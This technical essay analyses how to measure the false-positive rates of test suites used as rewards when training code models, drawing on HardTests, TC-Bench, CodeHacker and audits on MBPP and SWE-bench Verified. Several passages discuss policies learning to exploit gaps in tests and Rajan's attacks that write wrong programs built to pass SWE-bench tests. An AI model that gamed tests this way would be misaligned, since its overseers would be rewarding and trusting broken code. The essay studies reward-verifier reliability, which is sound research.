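Zhang uses two names for the wrong share in the MBPP experiments. A task's "leakiness" is computed from 16 programs sampled from the model before training, as the share of passing programs that fail the larger suite. "FP mass" is the same share among the rollouts that earn reward during training. Leakiness predicted FP mass well across tasks. Neither quantity is an FPR, because both denominators exclude programs that fail the original tests. If none of a task's 16 programs pass, its leakiness is undefined, whereas its FPR would be 0%.

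Precision also limits what a model can gain by trying again until a program passes. On a given problem, the probability that the first passing program is correct equals the precision, however many programs failed before it. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes this argument about imperfect verifiers in general. It reports a strong correlation between a model's single-attempt accuracy and its "false positive rate" on HumanEval and MBPP, and concludes that no amount of resampling lets a weak model match the single-attempt accuracy of a sufficiently strong one.

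By Bayes' rule, the wrong share would fall as models get stronger even if the tests caught the same fraction of every model's wrong programs, so the fall is not evidence that a stronger model's mistakes are easier to catch. Results from the HardTests collection suggest that they may be harder to catch.

### How HardTests makes its tests

*HARDTESTS* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) generated tests for contest problems to get better training rewards. Earlier collections such as TACO had language models write test inputs directly. This works for small inputs, but a model can't reliably write out a valid list of 100,000 numbers. *HARDTESTS* instead had GPT-4o write programs that produce the inputs.

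The model first writes a validator, which checks whether an input obeys the rules in the problem statement. It then supplies three types of input:

- **Direct inputs.** The model writes 10 small inputs that resemble the examples in the problem statement.
- **Regular inputs.** The model writes a program that generates random inputs, which runs 20 times. If the answers fall into categories such as "Yes" and "No", random inputs may nearly all have the same answer, so the model writes a separate generator for each category.
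- **Hacking inputs.** The model lists plausible but flawed ways of solving the problem, then writes a generator designed to defeat each one.

The validator discards illegal inputs. To get the expected outputs, He and colleagues run up to eight human solutions on each input. They keep the outputs on which two solutions agree, provided those two agree on more than 90% of the inputs. For about a quarter of the problems, the model also writes a custom program to compare answers. The process succeeded for 26,600 of the 32,500 problems they tried, with an average of 39 tests each.

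One of their examples shows why the hacking inputs matter. The task is to find the longest walk to the right that never goes up, along a row of up to 100,000 squares with different heights. A language model wrote a program that tries every starting square and walks as far as it can. On random heights, each walk ends after a step or two, so the program finishes quickly and passes. The hacking input is a row of 100,000 steadily falling heights, so every walk continues to the end and the program runs out of time.

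### Precision by difficulty

To measure precision, He and colleagues sampled 10 programs per problem from each of three language models. For 653 problems from the contest site AtCoder, they used the verdicts of the site's official tests as the reference. CodeContests doesn't include AtCoder problems, so the researchers recreated the CodeContests method of generating tests. The table gives precision for the weakest and strongest of the three models.

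| Difficulty | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B: TACO | CodeContests method | HardTests | GPT-4o: TACO | CodeContests method | HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 99.48% | 95.24% | 98.15% | 100% | 99.51% | 99.53% |
| 2 | 89.66% | 64.12% | 97.58% | 99.75% | 94.04% | 100% |
| 3 | 69.07% | 52.50% | 86.75% | 92.74% | 86.40% | 96.04% |
| 4 and above | 26.00% | 13.64% | 58.33% | 63.90% | 57.14% | 84.48% |

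On the easiest problems, all three suites look nearly perfect. On the hardest, 74% of the smaller model's programs that pass TACO's tests are wrong, compared with 42% of those that pass HardTests. Much of HardTests' improvement comes from its generator programs. At difficulty 3, precision for the smaller model is 42% with HardTests' direct inputs alone, 74% with the regular inputs added, and 87% with the hacking inputs as well.

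He and colleagues report percentages, but for the hardest problems these fit simple whole-number counts, which make it possible to compare the models' FPRs as well:

| Tests | Smaller model: correct accepted, of 15 | Wrong accepted | GPT-4o: correct accepted, of 300 | Wrong accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 13 | 37 | 216 | 122 |
| CodeContests method | 15 | 95 | 268 | 201 |
| HardTests | 14 | 10 | 294 | 54 |

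Both models wrote the same number of programs, and GPT-4o wrote fewer wrong ones. If these counts are right, all three suites still accepted at least twice as many wrong programs from GPT-4o as from the smaller model, so its FPR is higher on every suite. But its wrong share is at most half the smaller model's, because it wrote 20 times as many correct programs. The smaller model's precision on hard problems is based on only 15 correct programs.

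HardTests' advantage depends on who wrote the programs. On human submissions to another contest site, Codeforces, its average precision was 79.08%, slightly below TACO's 81.47%. He et al. suggest that less skilled programmers more often write programs that produce correct output but run too slowly, which HardTests' large inputs catch well. Among the wrong programs, 30.0% of those from the language models and 14.9% of those from people failed by exceeding the time limit.

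### The claim of over 90% false positives

He et al. also write that TACO has a false-positive rate of "more than 90% for difficult problems". If this figure is an FPR, TACO's tests for these problems would accept more than nine in ten wrong programs and so hardly test anything.

Their results suggest a wrong share instead. On the hardest Codeforces problems, TACO's precision for programs from the smaller model is 9.82%, so the wrong share is 90.2%. *HARDTESTGEN*, the conference version of the work, defines precision as the percentage of "actually correct code within the predicted correct ones", so the denominator is accepted programs. TACO's tests accepted all the correct programs in this group, so if the model's solve rate was 1%, the FPR was about 9%.

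The figure is an extreme case even as a wrong share. TACO's wrong share on the same level of Codeforces problems is 37% with GPT-4o's programs. *HardTestGen* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a later summary, gives TACO a precision of 17.8% on the hardest problems with the smaller model, which is a wrong share of 82%.

The way He and colleagues sampled the Codeforces programs may also have inflated it. Codeforces keeps its full tests private, so they had to submit programs to the site to learn which were correct. They submitted 5% of the cases where TACO, CodeContests and HardTests agreed, and 50% of the cases where they conflicted. They computed precision from the combined results and don't mention correcting for the different sampling rates.

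Suppose all three suites accept the same 100 correct programs, and TACO alone accepts another 20, all of them wrong. Then 17% of the programs TACO accepts are wrong. Submitting 5% of the first group and 50% of the second yields 5 correct programs and 10 wrong ones, so the wrong share appears to be 67%. Weighting each result by the inverse of its sampling rate would correct this. The AtCoder figures don't have this problem, and they put TACO's wrong share on the hardest problems at 74% for the smaller model.

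### Training with TACO and with HardTests

To find out whether better tests produce a better model, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, with GRPO on about 5,000 problems that appear in both TACO and HardTests. One run used TACO's tests as the reward and the other used HardTests, with all other settings the same. For each run, they selected the checkpoint with the best validation reward within the first 100 steps and evaluated it on 105 problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt passes the benchmark's tests, and pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten attempts does.

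| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 38.48% | 56.19% |
| Trained with TACO's tests | 36.95% | 57.14% |
| Trained with HardTests | 39.42% | 64.76% |

The clearest difference is in pass@10, where the HardTests model is 7.6 points ahead of the TACO model, or 8 problems out of 105. The differences in pass@1 are smaller. The 2026 summary concludes from the TACO model's drop of 1.5 points that bad rewards are worse than no reinforcement learning, but one run on 105 problems is weak evidence for that.

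The comparison also can't show how much of the gain came from rewarding fewer wrong programs, because the two suites differ in TPR as well. Averaged over the difficulty levels on AtCoder, TACO's tests accept 72% to 77% of the correct programs, depending on the model, and HardTests accepts 94% to 98%. One cause is that TACO has no custom programs for comparing answers, so in one case its tests reject a correct division because the result is printed to a different number of decimal places. A policy trained with HardTests gets more reward for correct programs and less for wrong ones, and either difference could have helped.

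A second experiment gives some idea of how noisy these scores are. He and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on its own answers to 4,989 problems, one answer per problem. One version used answers that passed HardTests, another used answers that failed, and a third used answers picked at random. Pass@10 followed the expected order, with 60.00% for passing answers, 57.14% for random ones and 54.92% for failing ones. Pass@1 was 36.00% for passing answers and 34.00% for failing ones, but only 32.75% for random ones, which should have scored between the two. This discrepancy is about as large as the changes in pass@1 from reinforcement learning with either set of tests.

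## Choosing the wrong programs and deciding that they are wrong

On the hardest AtCoder problems, all three test suites that He and colleagues compared seem to have had a higher FPR on GPT-4o's programs than on a much smaller model's. The tests were the same for both models, so a suite's FPR depends on the pool of wrong programs used to measure it.

Sorting the pool by bug shows why. Let w₁ be the share of wrong programs with bug 1, w₂ the share with bug 2, and so on, and let a₁, a₂, … be the shares of those programs that the suite accepts. Then

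FPR = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …

The suite determines the a's, and whoever assembles the pool sets the w's, even if unintentionally. Suppose a suite catches every off-by-one error and misses every integer overflow. Its FPR is 10% in a pool where one wrong program in ten has an overflow, and 60% in a pool where six in ten do.

### Four sources of wrong programs

| Source | What its FPR estimates | Likely error as an estimate for the policy in training |
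|---|---|---|
| Human submissions that an online judge rejected | How often the suite accepts mistakes that people make and the judge catches | Either way, because people make different mistakes; too low where the judge misses the subtlest ones |
| Samples from the policy | How often the suite accepts the policy's current mistakes | Small at first, but it may grow as the policy changes |
| Samples from other models | How often the suite accepts those models' mistakes | Probably too low for a weaker model and too high for a stronger one |
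| Programs written to pass while being wrong | How easily someone can find a gap in the tests | Too high, unless the policy learns to use the same gaps |

Samples from the policy are the natural choice for estimating exposure, because bugs appear in them about as often as they will at the start of training. But every new program needs a reference verdict, and a policy that solves a problem nearly every time produces few wrong programs for it.

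The policy also changes during training. Gupta and Joshi point out that almost all published error rates come from a fixed set of outputs. They suspect that such audits understate how often a policy learns to produce exploitable false positives, but they found no direct measurement of this in reinforcement learning. Someone who needs the rate at a later point in training can sample again from a checkpoint at that point.

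### Easy and hard mistakes in human submissions

Human submissions take little work to use because they already have verdicts, but the makeup of the pool still depends on which ones the researchers keep. Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, built the TestCase-Eval benchmark from 500 problems set in 2024 on the contest site Codeforces. It has 200 incorrect submissions per problem, in C++, Python and Java.

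Codeforces reports the number of the first test that each submission failed. Yang and colleagues sorted each problem's submissions by that number and graded the lowest 40% as easy to catch, the next 30% as medium and the top 30% as hard. These grades are rough because they depend on the order in which the site runs its tests.

In one of the benchmark's tasks, a language model is given a problem and one faulty program and must write a single input that exposes the fault. The table gives the share of faults exposed.

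| Test writer | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 52.7% | 42.5% | 33.2% | 43.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.9% | 34.3% | 30.3% | 36.5% |
| Human experts (20 problems) | 95.0% | 92.5% | 91.8% | 93.3% |

Qwen3-32B's overall score is the average of its three grades, with weights of 40%, 30% and 30%. The model would have scored 33.2% on a pool of only hard programs and 52.7% on a pool of only easy ones.

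How often tests expose a wrong program also depends on how the program fails. Qwen3-32B exposed 52.2% of the programs that gave wrong answers but only 21.2% of those that ran out of time. One likely reason is that the instructions asked for small inputs, on which a slow program still finishes in time. In the HardTests data, the share of wrong programs that failed by running out of time was twice as large for models as for people, so a suite without large inputs would expose a smaller share of the models' wrong programs.

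Yang and colleagues also removed programs that failed the basic tests, keeping only those that fail on less obvious inputs. This makes sense for comparing test writers, but it raises the FPR. Suppose a policy writes 100 wrong programs, 50 of which fail on the first example, and the suite accepts 10 of the other 50. The FPR is 10% over all the wrong programs and 20% over the filtered ones. Bayes' rule multiplies the FPR by the share of all rollouts that are wrong, so using 20% instead of 10% would double the predicted number of wrong programs that earn reward.

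Some wrong programs never enter a pool of this kind because the judge accepted them. During Codeforces contests, participants can attack one another's accepted programs by submitting an input that breaks them. *Codehacks* counts 393,382 successful attacks, each on a program that had passed the site's tests at the time. If the site doesn't later add the missing tests, the program keeps its "correct" label. A weaker training suite would probably accept many of the same programs, so leaving them out makes its FPR look lower than it is.

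### Programs selected or written to pass

Selection can also raise the FPR, even to 100%. Shi and colleagues used an agent called CodeHacker to write the targeted tests they added to CodeContests+. For a separate benchmark, CodeHackerBench, they collected about 6,000 human submissions that were officially judged wrong but passed the original CodeContests+ tests. The original tests have an FPR of 100% on this pool by construction, so the figure doesn't measure how often they accept wrong programs in general.

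The agent CodeHacker runs a faulty program on small inputs to find where it breaks, then writes code that generates the attacking input. An attack counts only if the standard solution handles the same input. CodeHacker broke 64.83% of the programs it attacked when it used the language model DeepSeek V3.2, and 23.76% with the model's reasoning turned off.

CodeHacker writes tests to defeat existing programs. An auditor can instead have a model write wrong programs to defeat existing tests, as in Rajan's attacks on SWE-bench Verified. Nearly all the programs in the resulting pool have bugs that the suite misses, even if those bugs are rare in ordinary attempts. Adversarial pools are therefore good for finding tests to repair but poor for predicting how often tests will accept wrong programs at the start of training. They become more relevant if training teaches the policy to look for gaps in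 the tests.

### Mistakes from stronger models

Auditors sometimes use samples from another model because they are already available. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured how much this choice can matter. They had 15 language models solve problems and then had each model judge all the solutions. The judging model worked through each solution without seeing the right answer, then gave a verdict of correct or incorrect.

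On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model, and 83% of those by Qwen3-32B, a stronger one (these FPRs correspond to TNRs of 0.68 and 0.17). Zhou and colleagues calculated the rates only on problems that every model got wrong at least once, so the strong models' mistakes did not come from a separate set of harder problems.

Their explanation is that weak models make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves. A stronger model may miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake to a wrong answer. Another language model, asked to look for surface errors, found fewer in the solutions of stronger models.

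The verifier in this study is a language model rather than a test suite, and none of the tasks involved code. A coherent argument that misleads a reader can't change a program's output. For test suites, the question is whether a stronger model's bugs affect fewer inputs, which would make them harder to catch with a fixed set of tests. The HardTests counts suggest that they do, but the two models' wrong programs may have come from different problems. Zhang's experiments include a comparison on real tests, but we can't interpret it without knowing how often the reference verdict is wrong.

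### A hundred wrong programs with three bugs

Even within one source, many wrong programs may share a few bugs. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, propose a way to thin out such a pool (this is not the Luo who sorted coding agents' passing attempts). They used it to build TC-Bench, a benchmark for methods of writing tests. For each problem, the method works as follows:

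1. Run every wrong program on every official test and record the results in a matrix, with a row for each program and a column for each test. An entry is 1 if the program fails the test and 0 if it passes.
2. Drop the problem if a single test catches every wrong program, and drop any program that fails more than 80% of the tests.
3. Calculate the rank of the matrix, which is the largest number of rows such that none is a weighted sum of the others. Drop the problem if the rank is below 5.
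4. Choose that many independent rows (a basis), with as little overlap between them as possible.

Luo and colleagues measure the overlap between two programs as the number of tests that both fail divided by the number that at least one fails. They look for the basis with the lowest average overlap. Checking every possible basis would take too long, so their algorithm starts from a random one, swaps programs in and out as long as the average falls, and repeats this from many starting points.

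Here is an invented pool of 100 wrong programs for one problem with four tests. (The real method would drop a problem this small at step 3.)

| Failure pattern | Programs | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 20 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| R | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| S | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

There are four patterns, but the rank is 3 because row R is the sum of rows P and Q. A program with pattern R may contain both the bug that causes P and the bug that causes Q. The possible bases are P, Q and S; P, R and S; and Q, R and S. No two programs in the first basis fail the same test, so its average overlap is 0. The averages for the other two are 1/9 and 2/9. The method therefore keeps one program for each of the patterns P, Q and S, and drops the other 97.

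The rank also limits how many tests are needed to tell these patterns apart. Tests 2 and 3 give the same result on every program in the matrix, so tests 1, 2 and 4 are enough for these programs. A new program might fail test 3 alone, so deleting that test from a training suite would be risky.

Suppose two people write new suites for this problem. The first catches patterns P and R, and the second catches Q, R and S.

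| New suite | FPR on all 100 programs | FPR on the basis of three |
|---|---|---|
| Catches P and R | 21% | 67% |
| Catches Q, R and S | 70% | 33% |

Removing duplicates reverses the ranking. If the aim is to cover as many kinds of bug as possible, the second suite is better, and it scores higher on the basis. With the duplicates left in, pattern P would dominate the score, and catching the one program with pattern S would barely raise it.

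Removing duplicates is a mistake if the aim is to estimate exposure and the 100 programs came from the policy. The policy writes bug P in 70% of its wrong programs, and each one that passes earns reward. The first suite would accept 21 of the 100 and the second would accept 70. The repetitions show how often each bug occurs, and the basis discards that information.

TC-Bench shows how large the difference can be on real problems. It reduces 554,056 wrong submissions to 9,347, spread over 877 problems. On a sample of 100 problems, tests written by Claude 4 with one of the methods studied had an FPR near zero on the full pool and almost 50% on TC-Bench. A random sample of 20 programs per problem gave scores close to those on the full pool, as expected, because random sampling roughly preserves how common each bug is. TC-Bench removes programs that fail most tests as well as duplicates, and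 both contribute to the higher FPR.

A failure pattern can also cover more than one bug, since different bugs can fail the same official tests. Comparing the text of the programs can instead count one bug several times, because the same bug can appear in many different programs.

### Checking 2,821 apparent false positives

All of these pools rely on a reference verdict, and Zhang found that a stricter test suite can give a poor one. In the main model's training runs on MBPP, 2,821 rollouts earned reward from the original tests but failed the larger suite. Zhang first checked samples by hand, but a second check overturned the labels of 6 of the 20 programs that had been judged truly wrong. Zhang then classified all 2,821 under written rules, each approved by a human.

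Only 1,342 of the programs, or 47.57%, turned out to be truly wrong (with a wide margin of error, since they cluster on certain problems). Zhang put the others down to four causes:

- **Wrong expected answers.** The larger suite rejects correct code, as in the problem about runs of capital letters.
- **Illegal inputs.** One problem requires a whole number, but three of its extra tests supply values such as 1000000.0, which Python treats as a different type. Zhang blamed the suite for all 97 apparent false positives on this problem.
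- **Unstated conventions.** One problem says to remove names that start with a lowercase letter. The stored solution also requires the remaining letters to be lowercase, so programs that follow the statement fail 38 of the 111 extra tests.
- **Resource limits.** Some programs give the right answers but are too slow for the larger suite's biggest inputs.

Deciding whether a program is wrong is sometimes a matter of judgement. One problem asks whether the brackets in an expression balance, and the larger suite includes an empty expression, which the statement doesn't cover. For 60 of the 81 programs recorded on that problem, the empty expression was the only test they failed, and Zhang did not count them as wrong. Whether a slow program is wrong depends on whether speed was part of the task.

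The first set of rules had put the truly wrong share at 68.84%, and a later set lowered it to 59.91%. About 600 programs moved out of the truly wrong group between the first figure and the last. Zhang trusts the last figure most because new rules could only remove programs from that group, never add them. This guards against overstating the number of wrong programs, but offers less protection against a rule that removes programs that are actually wrong. Each revision also lowered the share by 9 to 12 points, so another round might lower it again.

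For the other two models that Zhang trained, 45.37% and 62.78% of the apparent false positives were real. The higher figure comes from the least thorough audit. Weighting each problem equally, instead of each program, raises the main model's share from 48% to 81%. On most problems, the apparent false positives are mostly real, and a minority of problems with faulty extra tests produce a large part of the mislabelled programs.

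### How mislabelled programs bias the FPR

Suppose the reference rejects 1,000 programs and the verifier accepts 150 of them, for a measured FPR of 15%. If only 47.57% of those 150 are truly wrong, 71 are false positives and the other 79 are correct programs that don't belong in the pool of wrong programs. The corrected FPR is 71 out of 921, or 7.7%, assuming that the 850 programs both suites reject are all wrong. The wrong share falls slightly more, to 47.57% of its measured value, because its denominator is all accepted programs, which relabeling doesn't change.

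This error grows with the solve rate. Let s be the solve rate and e the share of correct programs that the reference rejects, and suppose the verifier accepts every correct program. Then

measured FPR = [(1 − s) FPR + s e] / [(1 − s) + s e]

With a true FPR of 5% and a reference that rejects just 2% of correct programs, this gives:

| Solve rate (s) | Measured FPR |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 6.9% |
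| 90% | 19.5% |
| 99% | 68% |

A policy that solves nearly every problem writes few wrong programs, so even a few correct programs mislabelled as wrong can outnumber them. The measured FPR can therefore rise as models improve, even if their mistakes are no harder to catch.

A reference that accepts wrong programs usually causes the opposite bias. If the verifier accepts 10 of 100 wrong programs and the reference also accepts 4 of those 10, the measured FPR is 6 out of 96, or 6.3%, instead of 10%. When Shi and colleagues added CodeHacker's tests, their TPR on problems with custom grading fell slightly, from 96.62% to 96.38%. They attribute the drop to this kind of error, arguing that the newly rejected programs had hidden bugs that the official verdict missed. Experts checked 600 of the added tests and found all of them valid, which supports this explanation.

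Zhang's larger suite can make this error too, because it does not include the original tests. The two suites have no test in common on 313 of 378 problems. In the runs that used the larger suite as the reward, 987 of 70,431 rewarded programs failed the original tests. To avoid this error, the table below counts a program as correct only if it passes both suites.

It gives FPRs for the original MBPP tests, calculated from Zhang's pass rates for three models. The small model's programs are its training rollouts on 250 problems. The two larger models wrote four programs for each of the 378 problems in a separate study of whether they could spot their own mistakes.

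| Model | Pass both suites | Fail the original tests | Pass the original tests, fail the larger suite | Measured FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 50.0% | 41.2% | 8.8% | 18% |
| MiMo-v2.5-Pro | 73.4% | 15.0% | 11.6% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81.0% | 4.6% | 14.4% | 76% |

If the larger suite's verdicts are correct, the original tests accept three-quarters of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's wrong programs. But 184 of the model's 217 apparent false positives come from problems on which every program that passed the original tests failed the larger suite. We would expect this pattern if the larger suite were faulty, but it could also arise if the model misread the problem in the same way each time. Zhang warns against treating it as proof of a faulty test.

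If the larger suite were mistaken about all 184, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's FPR would fall to 32%. The same correction would lower MiMo-v2.5-Pro's to 15%, and the audit lowers the small model's to 9%. The three models stay in the same order, which is some evidence that stronger models' mistakes are harder for a test suite to catch too. The size of the effect is much less certain, because nobody has audited the larger models' programs in the same way and the small model worked on fewer problems.

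## Averaging over problems of different difficulty

A single FPR for a whole collection depends on how the problems are combined. The pooled average calculates one rate from the total counts across all problems, so every program counts equally. The problem average calculates a rate for each problem and takes the mean, so every problem counts equally. Machine-learning texts such as *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) call these micro and macro averaging, with classes in place of problems.

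In the running example they give quite different results:

| | Pooled average | Problem average |
|---|---|---|
| FPR | 22 / 196 = 11.2% | (50% + 10% + 12.5% + 0%) / 4 = 18.1% |
| Wrong share | 22 / 226 = 9.7% | (5.3% + 9.1% + 75% + 0%) / 4 = 22.3% |

The pooled FPR is the chance that the suite accepts a wrong program picked at random from all the wrong programs the policy wrote. The problem-average FPR is the chance that it accepts a wrong program if we first pick a problem at random and then pick one of that problem's wrong programs at random. The pooled wrong share is the exposure if training visits every problem equally often. The problem-average wrong share measures how much to distrust a pass on a randomly chosen problem.

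The two pooled figures also weight easy and hard problems differently. The pooled FPR weights each problem by its number of wrong programs, so C (hard) supplies 49% of the weight and A (easy) only 5%. The pooled wrong share weights each problem by its number of accepted programs, so C supplies 7% and A 42%.

Mixing pooled and problem-average rates in Bayes' rule causes errors. The policy's overall solve rate is 51%, and combining it with the pooled FPR correctly gives 9.7% as the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Using the problem-average FPR instead gives 14.8%.

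### When the two averages agree

Medical researchers have the same choice when they randomise whole hospitals or villages instead of individual patients. *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* (Kahan, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes an invented trial with three clusters of 10 people, where the treatment effect is 5, and three clusters of 100 people, where it is 1. The average effect is 1.4 if each person counts equally and 3 if each cluster does, and both are correct. When the effect is measured as a simple difference, as here, the two averages differ only if the effect varies with cluster size.

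For test suites, let nᵢ be the number of wrong programs on problem i and fᵢ the FPR there. Then

pooled FPR = problem-average FPR + cov(nᵢ, fᵢ) / mean(nᵢ)

where cov is the covariance, which is negative if problems with more wrong programs tend to have lower FPRs. In the running example it is −3.4 and the mean is 49, which accounts for the gap of about 7 percentage points. With the same number of wrong programs on every problem, the covariance is zero and the averages agree. Wang and colleagues took up to 100 incorrect submissions per problem for CodeContests+, so pooling their data would give something close to a problem average. Programs sampled from a policy are different, because the number of wrong ones depends on how hard the policy finds the problem.

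### 48% by program and 81% by problem

The pooled share and the problem average can differ widely on real data. In Zhang's audit of apparent false positives on MBPP, the share that were truly wrong was 47.57% when pooled (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%) and 80.8% when averaged over problems (interval 74.9% to 86.2%).

Four problems supply 329 of the 2,821 records, but only 23 of those 329 are truly wrong. These are the problems with non-integer inputs, with lowercase names, and with brackets, and one where correct programs ran too slowly. Without these four, the pooled share would be 53%. In the problem average, each of them counts no more than a problem with a single record. The audit found at least one truly wrong program on 94.3% of the problems it covered.

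The right figure for correcting an estimate of how much reward went to wrong programs is 47.57%, because reward was given once per record. The 80.8% figure is more useful for deciding whether a flagged problem is worth a closer look.

### Problems that drop out

Both averages cover only the problems on which the rate can be measured, and difficulty partly determines which those are.

Easy problems can drop out of an FPR estimate because they yield few wrong programs. The policy writes only 10 wrong programs in 100 on problem A, so an audit that requires at least 20 per problem would exclude it. The problem-average FPR would then fall from 18.1% to 7.5%, and the pooled FPR from 11.2% to 9.1%, even though the tests are the same. If problem A had the best tests instead, excluding it would raise both figures. More rollouts would keep such problems in the audit, but at a solve rate of 99% it takes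 about 1,000 rollouts to collect ten wrong programs.

Wang and colleagues required each problem to have at least 10 correct and 10 incorrect submissions, which removed about 1,500 of their 11,690 problems. A rule like this can remove very easy problems, which may have too few incorrect submissions, as well as very hard ones, which may have too few correct submissions.

A problem's wrong share is undefined if the suite accepts none of the sampled programs, so the hardest problems drop out of the average. If a suite accepts 1% of a policy's programs on some problem, there is an 85% chance that it accepts none of 16. In Zhang's audit before training, 21 of the 250 training problems had no passing program among the 16 sampled. One of Zhang's later comparisons counts these problems as "clean", along with those on which the audit found no false positives, although the audit had no evidence either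 way about these 21.

Leaving such problems out tends to make the problem-average wrong share too low, because by Bayes' rule the wrong share is usually highest where the policy rarely succeeds. The pooled wrong share is less affected, since a problem with almost no accepted programs gets almost no weight. The effect on the pooled share may grow later in training if the policy starts to write programs that pass on these problems.

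### Reweighting to the training mix

An audit often covers a different mix of easy and hard problems from the training run. The usual remedy is to sort the problems into difficulty groups, called strata, measure each stratum separately, and recombine the results in the proportions used for training. For stratum h, let mₕ be its share of the training rollouts, aₕ the share of its rollouts that the suite accepts, and bₕ the share that are both wrong and accepted. Then

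wrong share in training = Σ mₕbₕ / Σ mₕaₕ

In an invented example, two test suites both accept every correct program. The policy solves easy problems in 80% of its attempts and hard ones in 10%. Suite X has an FPR of 20% on easy problems and 5% on hard ones. Suite Y has an FPR of 5% on easy problems and 15% on hard ones.

| Training mix | Correct and accepted, per 10,000 rollouts | Wrong and accepted: X | Wrong and accepted: Y | Wrong share: X | Wrong share: Y |
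|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% easy, 10% hard | 7,300 | 405 | 225 | 5.3% | 3.0% |
| 20% easy, 80% hard | 2,400 | 440 | 1,100 | 15.5% | 31.4% |

Suite Y is better for the first mix and suite X for the second. If an audit used mostly easy problems and reported a single number, someone relying on it to train on mostly hard problems would choose the suite that rewards twice the share of wrong programs.

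The numerator and denominator of the wrong share must each be summed across difficulty levels before dividing. Suite X's wrong share is 4.8% on easy problems and 31.0% on hard ones. Averaging those shares with weights of 90% and 10% gives 7.4% instead of the correct 5.3%, because it gives too much weight to hard rollouts, few of which earn any reward.

Real suites differ by difficulty too, as the precision figures from He and colleagues show.

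Training mixes can also differ greatly from the collections they come from. In *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) started with 11,636 problems from CodeContests+. They had the model Qwen3-32B attempt each problem ten times and kept the problems with a pass rate between 0.2 and 0.9, about 3,300. An average over the full collection would mostly describe problems they discarded.

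This filter also shows a problem with measuring difficulty by pass rate. The CodeContests+ tests decided which attempts passed, so the filter selected on the acceptance rate, which includes false positives. Suppose the model never solves a problem, but the problem's tests accept 30% of the wrong programs. The problem would look moderately hard and stay in the training set, and all of its reward would go to wrong programs. Strata based on pass rates under the suite being audited have the same flaw. Human ratings, or solve rates under a stricter reference verdict, avoid it.

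### 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified

Rajan ran into this problem when testing whether models score higher on tasks with weak tests. Using the public results of 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, Rajan compared each submission's pass rate on the 14 tasks that the first version of the audit counted as breached with its pass rate on the other 35. On average, submissions scored 25.64 percentage points higher on the breached tasks.

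Wrong patches that pass could produce that gap, but the gap could also arise because the breached tasks are easier. SWE-bench Verified includes difficulty ratings that human developers made before any model attempted the tasks. Comparing only tasks with the same rating reduced the gap to 14.14 points, with a 95% interval of 11.80 to 16.48. The gap was positive for 123 of the 134 submissions.

Rajan considered measuring difficulty by the share of models that solve each task, but rejected this because weak tests raise that share. Suppose models truly solve two equally hard tasks in 40% of attempts, and one task's tests also accept a quarter of the wrong patches. That task's pass rate is then 55%. Matching on pass rates would pair it with an easier task that models truly solve 55% of the time, so the difference would be zero and the control would have removed the effect Rajan wanted to measure.

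That reasoning is sound, but the interval around 14.14 is much too narrow. Rajan combined the 134 gaps with a random-effects meta-analysis, a method for pooling separate studies that gives more weight to the more precise ones. The gaps don't come from separate studies, because every submission faced the same 49 tasks. If the 14 breached tasks are easier in some way that the human ratings don't measure, all 134 gaps rise together, and adding submissions doesn't average out the error.

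We can estimate roughly how much this matters. The reported interval implies a standard error of 1.2 points for the average, and therefore about 14 points for a typical submission (1.2 × √134). If the errors of any two submissions have a correlation of r, the standard error of the average is about

14 × √(r + (1 − r)/134)

With r = 0, this gives the reported 1.2 points. With r = 0.25, it gives 7 points, and the interval runs from just above 0 to about 28. With r = 0.5, the interval runs from about −5 to 33. The true correlation isn't reported, but it is unlikely to be near zero because models tend to find the same tasks hard.

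Rajan also reports an I² of 0%, meaning that the 134 gaps vary no more than expected by chance, and takes this as a sign that the effect doesn't depend on which models are included. Shared tasks would also make the gaps similar. With independent errors of 14 points around a true gap of 14, only about 113 of the 134 gaps should have been positive, but 123 were, which suggests that the errors may be correlated.

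Resampling the tasks, with all 134 results for each task kept together, would give a better interval. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), a study of tests written by language models, resamples problems instead of solutions for this reason. Resampling tasks still could not make up for the sample, in which the breached tasks come from only two software projects, astropy and django.

The weighting is also a problem because the meta-analysis gives more weight to submissions with lower estimated variance, which is smallest for pass rates near 0% or 100%. A submission that passes 10% of the tasks gets almost three times the weight of one that passes 50%. Kahan and colleagues warn that inverse-variance weights can produce an average that answers neither of the two natural questions. Here, the result is neither the gap for an average submission nor the gap for an average task.

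Human ratings are also a coarse measure of difficulty. Controlling for them removed nearly half of the original gap, and a finer measure might have removed more. The comparison also doesn't show whether the extra passing patches were wrong. It is consistent with weak tests inflating scores on SWE-bench Verified, but 49 tasks are too few to establish by how much.

### Weights that match GRPO

The pooled wrong share weights every rewarded rollout equally, but under GRPO a pass has a larger effect on the update when most rollouts on the same problem fail. We can derive the corresponding weights from the advantage formula.

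Suppose the verifier accepts a share q of a group of G rollouts. The mean reward is q and the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)), so each accepted program has an advantage of

(1 − q) / √(q(1 − q)) = √((1 − q)/q)

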